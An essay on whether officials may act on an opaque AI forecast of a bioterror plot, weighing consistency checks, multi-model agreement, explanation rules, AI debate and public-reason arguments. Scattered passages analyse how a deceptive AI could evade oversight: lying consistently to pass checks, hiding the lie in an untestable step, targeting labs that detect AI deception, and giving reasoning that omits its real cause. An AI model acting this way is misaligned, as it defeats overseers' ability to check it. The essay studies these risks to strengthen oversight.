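−2 × log[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)].

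A score of zero is perfect. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 1% and 89% also total ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because this measure, like the logarithmic score, gives a larger penalty when probabilities are near zero.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced the idea of testing forecasters for contradictions. They asked two OpenAI models 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored contradictions from 0 to 1 and counted any above 0.2 as strong.

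| Type of check | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong contradictions | GPT-4: strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only move one way, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but only a little better on the hardest, so complex checks may keep exposing mistakes as models improve. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite cut its strong contradictions on that check to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent.

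Fluri and his co-authors also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring some boards, which doesn't affect who should win, changed its estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. Large discrepancies were rare, occurring in about one in a thousand of the 200,000 positions in one test. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling. A guardian AI could likewise make excellent forecasts on average but occasionally an absurd one, which officials would need to search for deliberately.

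Passing these checks is somewhat correlated with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models on ten kinds of check and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and a poor Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions drawn from news reports. For a check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so that check is a poor guide to accuracy. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models of its day, failed 58% of the checks on events and their opposites on the platform questions. Models have improved a lot since then, so current failure rates may be much lower.

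Developers can also make an AI consistent without making it accurate. The same researchers built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions before answering. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its forecasts of real events reliably improved. An AI that answered 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

An AI that lies consistently can also pass consistency checks. If it believes the probability is 0.1% but has decided to report 30%, it can answer every related question as though 30% were true. Consistency checks are therefore much better at exposing mistakes than lies. They become more useful against lies when officials can find out the answers to some of the related questions. For example, an AI that falsely claims a 75% chance that the group has a culture risks exposure if inspectors keep finding nothing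 in similar cases. It can avoid contradicting itself or avoid claims that inspectors could test, but doing both becomes harder as officials ask more related questions. However, it could confine the lie to its estimate for the last step, the chance that a prepared group goes ahead, which officials have hardly any way to test.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched a language model's internal activity for a signal that behaves like truth, in that it takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. A reliable signal of this kind could show that an AI's report differed from what it had worked out. But the beliefs of an imaginary grader would also fit this pattern, so this test alone can't distinguish a signal for truth from one for the grader's beliefs.

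### A second opinion from another developer

Officials who also consult AIs from other developers might be harder for a deceptive AI to fool, but if the AIs share even a few errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a forecast is right.

Suppose, as before, that there is a 2% chance of a plot and that each AI raises the alarm for 90% of real plots and 5% of innocent groups. Suppose also that some share of the false alarms comes from a cause that affects every AI at once, such as a forged record in a database they all read, and that the AIs otherwise err independently. The table gives the probability of a plot when every AI consulted raises the alarm.

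| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Two AIs | Three AIs | Five AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| One in ten | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Half | 39% | 37% | 33% |

If the AIs' errors are fully independent, three AIs agreeing that a plot is real is enough to make officials nearly certain. If one false alarm in ten has a common cause, officials can't get much past 75% confidence, however many AIs agree. Adding more AIs eventually makes unanimity less convincing, because each extra AI might miss a real plot, while a common cause always triggers a false alarm in all of them.

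Models seem to share errors often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Nobody has measured this for forecasts of secret plots, so we don't know which row of the table applies.

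If two AIs agree that a building should be raided, that should be better evidence that neither is lying than that neither is mistaken, since two dishonest AIs with unrelated goals would usually want different buildings raided. But some targets would appeal to any dishonest AI, such as a laboratory that detects deception in AI systems, so officials should discount agreement most when the target is someone who oversees AI. They can also make collusion harder by asking the second AI about a hundred buildings, so that it doesn't learn which one matters.

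### Deferring without proof of honesty

Some people who take deception seriously still expect to defer to AI. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt makes the case for deferring to AIs that would do nearly all the work of building safer successors, defend against outside dangers such as bioweapons, and make the strategic decisions.

Greenblatt wants to rely heavily on behavioural tests, but he thinks they are of limited use if an AI is optimizing against them. Developers would first have to rule out AIs that consistently fake good behaviour, people who tamper with the training data, inputs that hijack the AI after testing, and tests so obvious that the AI acts differently in them. His post mostly assumes that someone has solved these problems separately. Officials with the pathogen forecast can't assume that, because they are trying to find out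 whether the AI is deceiving them. Even with these problems solved, the tests would have to show that an AI that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

His reasons for deferring anyway are mostly problems with the alternatives. As AIs become more capable, people who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind those who don't. Methods of restraining an untrustworthy AI will also stop working at some level of capability, so refusing to trust a very capable system does not make it safe. He thinks full deference is probably the best option if people have no time left, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He says it would pose huge risks and that buying more time would be far better.

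He also hopes that the first AIs would not need to be perfect, because sufficiently trustworthy and sensible ones would make the next ones more so. If they get a good start, he tentatively gives them a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over the dangers. He admits it is unclear how easily developers could reach that starting point.

Greenblatt recommends deferring first to AI systems about as capable as top human experts, rather than to one like the guardian in the pathogen case. His reason is that more capable systems are more likely to be scheming and are harder to oversee. The expert-level systems could then examine whether to trust stronger ones. By this reasoning, a government should be wary of starting with an AI that forecasts better than everyone who might check it. It could use a weaker, better-tested AI to judge the stronger one's warnings,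 although the weaker AI might not be able to follow the argument either.

He also allows for partial deference, in which people rely on AIs for some tasks and keep others. For instance, officials could trust the guardian AI's judgment about which purchase records belong together but have people decide what to do about the building. His argument from lack of time gives only limited support for a raid, because the officials have up to 60 days. If they turn down one raid, they can still watch the building, send inspectors, or consult another AI the next day.

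## Requiring an explanation

Officials who can't tell whether the AI is honest might adopt a rule that nobody may use force based on a forecast unless the AI explains it. If the guardian AI could not justify its 30% estimate, the police would not enter the building. Police normally have to give a judge their reasons before searching a house, so requiring the same of an AI seems modest. How much the rule protects people depends on what officials accept as an explanation.

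People who require an explanation might want an argument that they can follow from the evidence to the conclusion. The AI could write that the group has bought a fermenter and growth medium, that one member trained in microbiology, that another has praised past attacks, and that few groups with all these features are harmless. They might instead want facts that investigators can confirm, such as the supplier's name, the delivery dates and the address. Or they might want an account of how the AI produced its estimate, for example that the deliveries raised it from 0.1% to 5% and thousands of smaller clues raised it to 30%.

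Officials can get any of these without the others. An AI could write a sensible argument that had no part in producing its forecast. A complete account of how it produced the number might run to a million pages. Every fact it cited could be true, and its estimate of 30% could still be far too high.

### Facts that investigators can confirm

Pointers to facts are useful because finding something can be much harder than checking it. A person looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to make 8,051 may have to try 22 primes before reaching 83, which works. If given the answer, 83 × 97, they can check it with one multiplication, without trusting whoever supplied it.

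The guardian AI could do the hard part of an investigation in the same way. No police force could read every purchase record in the country, but once the AI names a building, an officer can ring the supplier, confirm the deliveries and look up the members' training in an afternoon. Suppose the officials judge these facts to be 50 times as likely if the group is planning a release as if it isn't. The facts alone would then raise the probability from the 0.1% that the officials assumed before any warning to 4.8%, just above the 4% at which the raid is worthwhile. The officials could then approve the raid without believing the AI's 30%.

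True facts can still mislead when they are selectively reported. If the AI looks for 100 unrelated suspicious patterns, and each turns up by chance in 1% of innocent groups, about 63% of innocent groups will match at least one. An official who hears only that this group matches a pattern found in 1% of innocent groups will give the match far too much weight. She also needs to know how many patterns the AI tried and what contrary evidence it found.

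Some facts are hard to confirm without force. The most informative one is whether the group has a dangerous culture in its freezer, but the police would have to enter the building to find out, which is what they were trying to justify. A health inspection would be milder, though it might alert the group.

### Thousands of weak signals

Checking facts helps much less when a forecast rests on many clues that are each very weak evidence. Suppose the AI found 2,000 of them, such as odd delivery times and small changes in phone use, and each is 0.3% more likely to appear if the group is planning a release than if it isn't. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds of a planned release by 1.003²⁰⁰⁰, or about 400, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 29%.

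Investigators could confirm all 2,000 clues and still not know whether 29% was right, because tiny errors in the weights change the answer enormously.

| How much more likely each clue is if there is a plot | Probability of a release |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 29% |
| 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.3%, but half the clues merely repeat the other half | 2% |

Nobody could measure these weights directly. If a clue appears in 50% of innocent groups and 50.15% of plotting ones, a researcher would need records of well over a million groups of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

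The AI could summarize its 2,000 clues by writing that the group behaves like past plotters, but this would only restate the forecast. Computer scientists sometimes build a simpler system with readable rules and test whether it gives the same answers as the opaque one. That test can mislead when alarms are rare. If the AI raises an alarm about one group in a thousand, a rule that never raises one agrees with it 99.9% of the time.

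### Why officials might owe people reasons

People might be entitled to an explanation even if it did not make raids more accurate. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that a good purpose is not enough to justify governing other people. Those in power must also follow proper procedures and have the right to rule, which in his view comes from democratic authorization. Citizens who can't tell whether officials meet these standards can't hold them to account or give informed authorization. He concludes that officials must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

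Lazar compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. Even if things happen to go well, that person has less control over his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied, what data it used, who authorized it, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, but he does not ask for every step of the AI's calculation. Officials could answer many of these questions about the raid. They could also rerun the AI with some records removed, and if removing one doubtful invoice lowered the forecast to 2%, that would be a good reason not to send the police. But Lazar also wants to know that a system acts for the right reasons, and officials who relied on 2,000 weak signals could not show that.

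His position allows some exceptions for emergencies. A valuable enough goal can justify using power that falls short of these standards if no less objectionable means would achieve it, although using power this way is still wrong in some respect. Preventing 100,000 deaths seems valuable enough, but the officials would still have reason to consider whether watching or inspecting the building would work before they raided it.

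Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, focuses more on the people a decision affects. She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, contest a mistake, or influence what the rules are. She calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy, and argues that powerful institutions people can't avoid must provide the explanations needed for it.

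Evidence of a mistake may not be enough. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs and learned only that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates as well as explanations. An innocent tenant who is told only that an AI gave her building 30% would be in much the same position as Behm.

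Vredenburgh thinks that when a decision imposes a serious harm, the right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. Taken literally, this would forbid the raid. But her cases mostly concern jobs, loans and welfare payments, and she says that a right must not impose burdens that other people could reasonably reject. The burdens she considers are mostly paperwork, expert help and less accurate decisions. A city's residents could reasonably reject a right that left them facing a 30% risk of an epidemic.

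The tenant's claim is stronger after the raid, when she wants to clear her name and an explanation is less likely to help plotters escape. Other philosophers doubt she has even this claim. *No right to an explanation* argues that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

### Reliability without insight

Many people use things they can't explain. Doctors prescribe some drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands, because trials show that patients recover. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a similar attitude to computer simulations, which involve far more steps than any person could check. It argues for computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

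They adapt this from a theory by Alvin Goldman, who also proposed the five kinds of evidence about experts. In his example, one good cup of espresso might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. People can know this without understanding how the machine works, provided they have evidence that it is reliable. For simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence:

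- Verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation tests whether the results match measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether quite different models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, though one put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher.
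- A history of successes and failures with the techniques used.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

The guardian AI would do badly on this list today. Its programmers can't verify it against a mathematical model of plots, because there isn't one. Validation needs known outcomes, but these are scarce for engineered pathogens, and when the police intervene, nobody learns what would have happened. The AI's history of forecasting elections is weaker evidence than it seems, since the two philosophers warn that a successful method can become unreliable in a completely different domain. They accept that people must rely more on expert judgment where data are scarce, as in climate science, but officials would be consulting the AI because it was supposed to be better than the experts. The best remaining evidence would be agreement from differently built AI systems, which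 is weaker if they share errors.

Durán and Formanek add that anyone who relies on a test needs reasons to think the test itself is reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. Lazar points out that researchers can measure a treatment's success in trials, that patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same outcome. These conditions often fail when a government uses an AI to predict behaviour. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. Nor can anyone find out what a group would have done if it had not been raided. So people can consistently accept drugs whose workings are unexplained while refusing raids based on unexplained forecasts, at least until someone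 finds a way to test the forecasts.

### Whether explanations help people judge

Requiring explanations protects people only if they find true ones more convincing than false ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this. In its experiments, first published in June and since revised, AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

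The debaters then practised against the AI for two four-hour sessions and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They remained 4.1 points behind. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

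Participants were very bad at noticing the difference. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An official reading a fluent account of a pathogen plot could easily make the same mistake.

Unlike the survey participants, officials have staff who can check claims for them. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that is too slow to help an official who must approve a raid tonight. The experiments suggest that officials could protect themselves by limiting the AI to a dozen claims and having investigators check each one before anybody reads the argument that connects them.

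The appearance of reasoning can also encourage trust. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, November 2026) argues that these steps make a system look like a person thinking, and that users who also assume machines are cleverer than people may then defer to it without good reason. The paper reports no new experiment but draws on studies of doctors and medical AI, in which explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. When one explanation contradicted medical facts, some participants assumed that the model must know something they did not.

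In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people relied more on AI advice when they saw explanations, while experienced doctors were better at resisting the AI's mistakes. Officials would have less experience with pathogen plots than doctors have with skin conditions, so they may behave more like the lay people.

Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. That seems too strong when the reasons point to facts. In one experiment they cite, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when it supplied citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. An official should therefore ask for the supplier's telephone number and call it.

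### Setting two AI systems against each other

A second AI could argue against the raid. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes this kind of debate, in which two AI systems take opposite sides and a person judges. The debate is meant to narrow a large disagreement to a small point that the judge can check. If one system claims that forty thousand records show a plot, its opponent can pick out the weakest step, perhaps a delivery dated 3 May, and the judge needs to look up only that delivery.

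Debate has worked fairly well when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), gave two language models a story that the judges could not read and had them defend rival answers to questions about it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, and 60% of the time with neither the story nor the debate. The models could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts they did not need to take on trust.

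A Google DeepMind study from the same year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found mixed results when the judge was a weaker AI with the same information as the debaters. That is closer to the officials' problem with a forecast they can't follow. More encouragingly, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that hearing two opposing AI advisers, rather than one, improved people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4% to 10%. But the researchers already knew the right answers, which nobody would in the case of the building.

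A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to name the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes rules under which the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the steps. A forecast built from 2,000 weak signals violates this assumption, since changing each signal's weight from 0.3% to 0.2% reduces the forecast probability from 29% to 5%.

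### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

An AI's explanation may be sensible and still not describe how it reached its answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1.

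Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so officials shouldn't take length as a sign of candour. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

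For the pathogen forecast, the equivalent of a hint might be a note in the file showing that a senior official already suspects the group. The AI could raise its forecast because of the note, then write a three-page explanation about fermenters that doesn't mention it. Officials could test for this by removing the note and running the AI again. They would learn more from that than from asking the AI whether the note had mattered.

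Written reasoning can still be informative. Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) argues that if a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of the work. Connecting purchase records to a particular building might well be such a task, but estimating how suspicious the group seems overall might not be, because the model could do that in one step from patterns it learned in training. So the written reasoning may be a better guide to how the AI found the building than to why it chose 30%.

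Even a faithful explanation of a wrong forecast might not lead people to reject it. Lack and colleagues know of no evidence that explanations of this kind help people reject incorrect AI answers.

### What the rule would cost

Officials could at least measure how well an AI's explanations help them tell true warnings from false ones. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) recommends comparing how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything, and running experiments to find which kinds of argument lead people to the truth. A government could have the AI argue for a raid in old cases, some with real plots and some without, and count how often officials agree in each group.

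Suppose the AI issues 100 warnings like the pathogen forecast. As before, each raid does harm equivalent to 2,000 deaths, and averts 50,000 deaths on average if the plot is real. The table shows net deaths averted under three assumptions about what officials accept.

| Warnings on which officials act | If 30 of the plots are real | If 5 are real |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, with no explanation | 1,300,000 | 50,000 |
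| 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones | 1,096,000 | 116,000 |
| 80% of both | 1,040,000 | 40,000 |

If 5 of the plots are real, requiring explanations does a lot of good, provided that officials are twice as likely to accept a true explanation as a false one. If 30 are real, the same requirement leads to a net loss of 204,000 lives, because the six plots that officials miss outweigh the 42 needless raids that they avoid. The requirement therefore does more harm as the forecaster improves. The calculation leaves out dishonest AI systems that choose harmful targets. Including them would strengthen the case for the requirement if officials often rejected their explanations.

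If false explanations are as convincing as true ones, the requirement does harm in both cases. The requirement may itself make false explanations more convincing. If officials won't approve a raid without a convincing explanation, a developer has a reason to train its system to be convincing, and it is much easier to measure whether officials agreed than whether they were right to agree. A ministry choosing between two AI systems might then buy the one that argues better, even if the other forecasts better.

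Explanations can also help plotters avoid detection. Vredenburgh wants people to understand the rules so that they can change their behaviour. That is a good reason to tell loan applicants how a bank assesses them, but a plotter who learned that buying the fermenter had exposed him would buy the next one in parts, through several people. Closed hearings would keep most of the details from him, although a legal duty to give suspects the gist of the case could still reveal some.

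The rule would also block some correct warnings because they have no short explanation. Human investigators might eventually find a plot on their own if it leaves a few conspicuous facts behind. The AI is more likely to be needed when the evidence consists of thousands of weak signals, but it can't explain those warnings. Plotters who knew about the rule could exploit this by avoiding any purchase or message that would look suspicious on its own, so the rule would protect the most careful groups best.

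## Refusing or limiting action on forecasts nobody can check

A government that doesn't want to rely on the AI's explanations could adopt a stricter rule that forbids coercive action on an uncheckable forecast, however good the forecaster is. The guardian AI could still report its 30% forecast. Officials could still watch the building, call suppliers and send drugs to nearby hospitals, because none of this uses force. But the police could not break down the door until someone had found evidence that people could assess for themselves.

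The rule is hard to defend because it applies "however good the forecaster." Many doubts about the AI would fade if its record improved, so anyone who wants the rule to apply even to an excellent forecaster needs arguments that don't depend on the forecaster's mistakes.

### Reasons that the people inside could accept

John Rawls and other defenders of "public reason" hold that a society's rules must be justifiable to everyone they bind, although reasonable people disagree about religion, morality and much else. Applied to the raid, the argument goes like this:

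1. A government may use force on people only for reasons that they could accept.
2. They can't accept a reason that they have no way to assess.
3. The tenants have no way to assess an uncheckable forecast.
4. So the government may not raid their building because of the forecast.

The first premise is mostly about respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Charles Larmore thinks that people who use only threats to make others conform treat them as mere means and ignore their capacity to reason. Most versions of the premise ask what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned better. The premise doesn't require actual agreement, since that would let a burglar veto the law against burglary.

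Whether the second premise holds depends on how much the theory idealizes the tenant. A tenant who knew everything would know whether her neighbours had a pathogen, and one who could reason as well as the AI could assess its forecast. But a tenant only slightly better informed than the real one still couldn't assess it. Philosophers disagree about how much to idealize, so by this argument the raid is impermissible on some versions of the theory and permissible on others.

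They also disagree about what makes a reason acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out three standards. A reason is "intelligible" if other people can see that it is good by the standards of the person offering it. It is "accessible" if it is good by standards everybody shares, and "shareable" if everybody could also adopt it as their own. An official's trust in the AI is probably intelligible to the tenants. Whether it is accessible depends on the evidence behind the AI. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decisions, notes that Rawls let public reasons include "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". An eclipse forecast meets this condition, but a forecast of a secret plot currently doesn't.

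If the AI acquired a long record of correct forecasts about plots, the tenants could assess that record without following the AI's calculations. The record would then be an accessible reason for the raid, and the third premise would no longer rule the raid out. Rawls's version therefore supports refusing raids only while the AI lacks such a record.

David Estlund's version is harder to satisfy because it requires political justifications to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which roughly means all reasonable ones. According to *Authority and Expertise*, he accepts that political experts may well exist, but holds that claims to expertise usually fail this test and so can't justify giving anyone authority. A resident might agree that the AI is a good forecaster and still suspect that it favours its developer or has aims of its own. A better record wouldn't make her suspicion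 unreasonable, because a strategic forecaster could have the same record.

*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, contends that Estlund's requirement doesn't rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces such rule in a way that avoids his objection. On their approach, residents would elect the officials who decide whether to consult the AI, and could vote them out. They would not have to agree that the AI is an expert.

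### Answering for the raid

The second argument for the strict rule is that anyone who orders force should be able to answer for it afterwards, which includes explaining why the police went to this building. An official who relied on an uncheckable forecast can only reply that the AI gave 30%, so she shouldn't have given the order.

Lazar separates justifying a decision from explaining it. A justification shows that the decision was permissible, while an explanation shows how officials reached it and whether they had the authority to make it. He thinks people may need explanations most when a decision was wrong. *Lecture I* (2024), on government by algorithm, adds that people should be able to verify that their rulers followed the rules. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) cites a concern like Vredenburgh's, that opaque systems make decisions harder to contest.

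But an official can account for much of her decision without understanding the forecast. She can say who tested the AI, why the government set the threshold where it did, what else she tried first, and whether she asked about the tenant in the basement. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a defect in legitimacy, but it asks for a governing framework whose reasons ordinary people can understand, not for people to be able to analyze every output. That standard seems right for closing a building for three days. It is much less satisfying if the police shoot someone, because the family will want to know why the police were there, and a description of the approval process doesn't tell them.

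### An invitation to abuse

The last argument is that some people would exploit the government's policy once they knew about it. If officials act on forecasts they can't check, anyone who can change a forecast can send the police to an address. False forecasts that lead to raids are hard to expose, so this power will attract people who want to misuse it.

People could also cause a false forecast by tampering with the AI or its data. A minister could have an engineer adjust the model before an election. A supplier could ruin a competitor by adding forged purchases to the database the AI reads, without altering the model. Hoaxers already send armed police to people's homes by reporting invented emergencies, which is called "swatting". A forged record might work better than a phone call because there would be no caller to question.

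Unlike the first two arguments, this one becomes stronger as the AI improves, because officials will question an excellent forecaster less. It also explains why refusal has to be public and reliable, since a government that makes exceptions for frightening forecasts gives forgers a reason to write them. However, the incentive depends on what a forger can gain. If a forged record could lead only to a visit from health inspectors, few people would bother to forge one, so limiting the response can achieve much of what refusal would.

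### The people whom refusal leaves unprotected

If the warning is true and the government refuses to act on it, up to 100,000 people die, and they too could ask for a justification that they could accept. Boettcher criticizes theories that demand public justification for what the state does but not for what it fails to do. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that citizens have a right to have political power over them exercised competently, and that universal suffrage should therefore be replaced in most cases with voting restricted to competent citizens. Residents could accept the premise but reject that conclusion, and complain that a government which discards its best forecasts is incompetent.

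A defender of the strict rule can reply that the state itself raids the tenants, whereas the plotters do the killing. Most people accept that this difference matters to some degree, and it could settle the matter if the two harms were similar in size. But it is hard to believe that the difference outweighs a 30% chance of 100,000 deaths.

The better reply is that the rule allows precautions and forbids only force. If there is an even chance that the AI is reliable, the earlier figures imply that the raid would avert an expected 5,525 deaths, while watching the building and stockpiling drugs would avert 2,910. Following the rule would therefore lead to about 2,615 more expected deaths per warning, or fewer if a dishonest AI would gain from the raid. This is still a large loss, and the people who would die have done nothing to deserve it.

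Plotters could get around the strict rule, as they could a rule that requires explanations, by planning in ways that only the AI can detect. The AI could still tell investigators where to look. That would help if the plotters kept a culture in a freezer, but not if they left only faint traces until the last day. A better AI would detect more plots of the second kind, so the strict rule would waste more of the AI's ability as it improved.

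### Agreeing to the procedure in advance

People often accept procedures whose outputs they can't check. When a fire alarm sounds in an office, everyone has to leave, although nobody on the stairs knows whether there is a fire. They would have agreed to that rule beforehand. Perhaps residents could also agree to a law on AI warnings before anyone knows whose building a warning will be about.

Public reason may require justifying a law that authorizes preventive raids, say a "Preventive Raids Act", rather than each raid under it. The encyclopedia entry on public justification states that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Rawls applied his version of this principle to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, while Gerald Gaus and Jonathan Quong apply theirs to laws. On Gaus's "convergence" view, people may endorse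 the Act for different reasons, one because she fears epidemics and another because he trusts its compensation scheme.

Real consent is hard to get, though. A parliament can pass the Act over the objections of a minority, but that minority has not consented to it. Estlund has proposed "normative consent", which treats people as bound if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this would bind people to whichever procedure solves the moral problem best, even if it is undemocratic and some of them could reasonably reject it. This is alarming in the case of a guardian AI, because if it is wrong to refuse the best protection against epidemics, a good enough AI would acquire authority over people who had voted against it.

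The fire alarm also has advantages that the AI lacks. An engineer can test it with smoke, so people know roughly how often it fails. It empties the whole building, so nobody bears the burden for the others' safety, and a false alarm takes only twenty minutes of their time. An Act on AI warnings could share some of these features if it allowed only mild measures and spread their burden fairly. But nobody has a reliable error rate for forecasts of plots, so residents can't tell what they are agreeing to. Their consent also can't justify a strike on another country, whose inhabitants never had a vote.

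So the strict rule seems too strict for measures like a short closure and about right for killing people. A Cold War case that people often cite in favour of disobeying machines concerns lethal action.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow whose staff vetted satellite warnings of nuclear attack. The computers indicated a US missile launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction. In the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov* thirty years later, he put the odds that night at 50-50 and said he was never sure the alert was false.

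No missiles arrived. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), sunlight had probably reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana and into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as the glow of rocket exhaust.

Petrov had several ways to question the alert. He believed an American attack would be massive, and the alert reported only five missiles. The warning had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly that he grew suspicious. The satellite system was also new that year. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer readouts.

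The radar evidence may have been weaker than it seems. Forden and his co-authors say the radars could give as much as 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30. So for about the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real. Shipler (2022) quotes an arms-control specialist who says radar comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites, but Shipler replies that it did provide one in 1983. Who is right depends on how long Petrov waited. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that he described the decision as partly an educated guess.

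His expectation that any real attack would be massive would have led an officer to believe another false alarm. On 9 November 1979, as Forden and colleagues recount, American missile crews received a warning that a massive Soviet strike was on its way.

It is also unclear how close the world came to war. The BBC says a Soviet retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed the alert on. But the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, so he may not have been the only barrier. Podvig (2003) argues in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that Soviet planners never treated launching on warning as their main option. They expected hours or days of visible tension before any nuclear war, and were apparently confident that enough of their forces would survive a small attack to retaliate.

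If Podvig is right, waiting would have added little to the Soviet Union's losses even if the five missiles had been real. Retaliation would also have done little to save the cities they were heading for. In the expected-loss formula, the share of deaths that acting would avert was close to zero, while the harm of acting on a false alarm was enormous. By that formula, Petrov was right to wait even with a 50% chance that the attack was real. His case doesn't help us choose between the strict rule and the expected-loss argument, because both support what he did.

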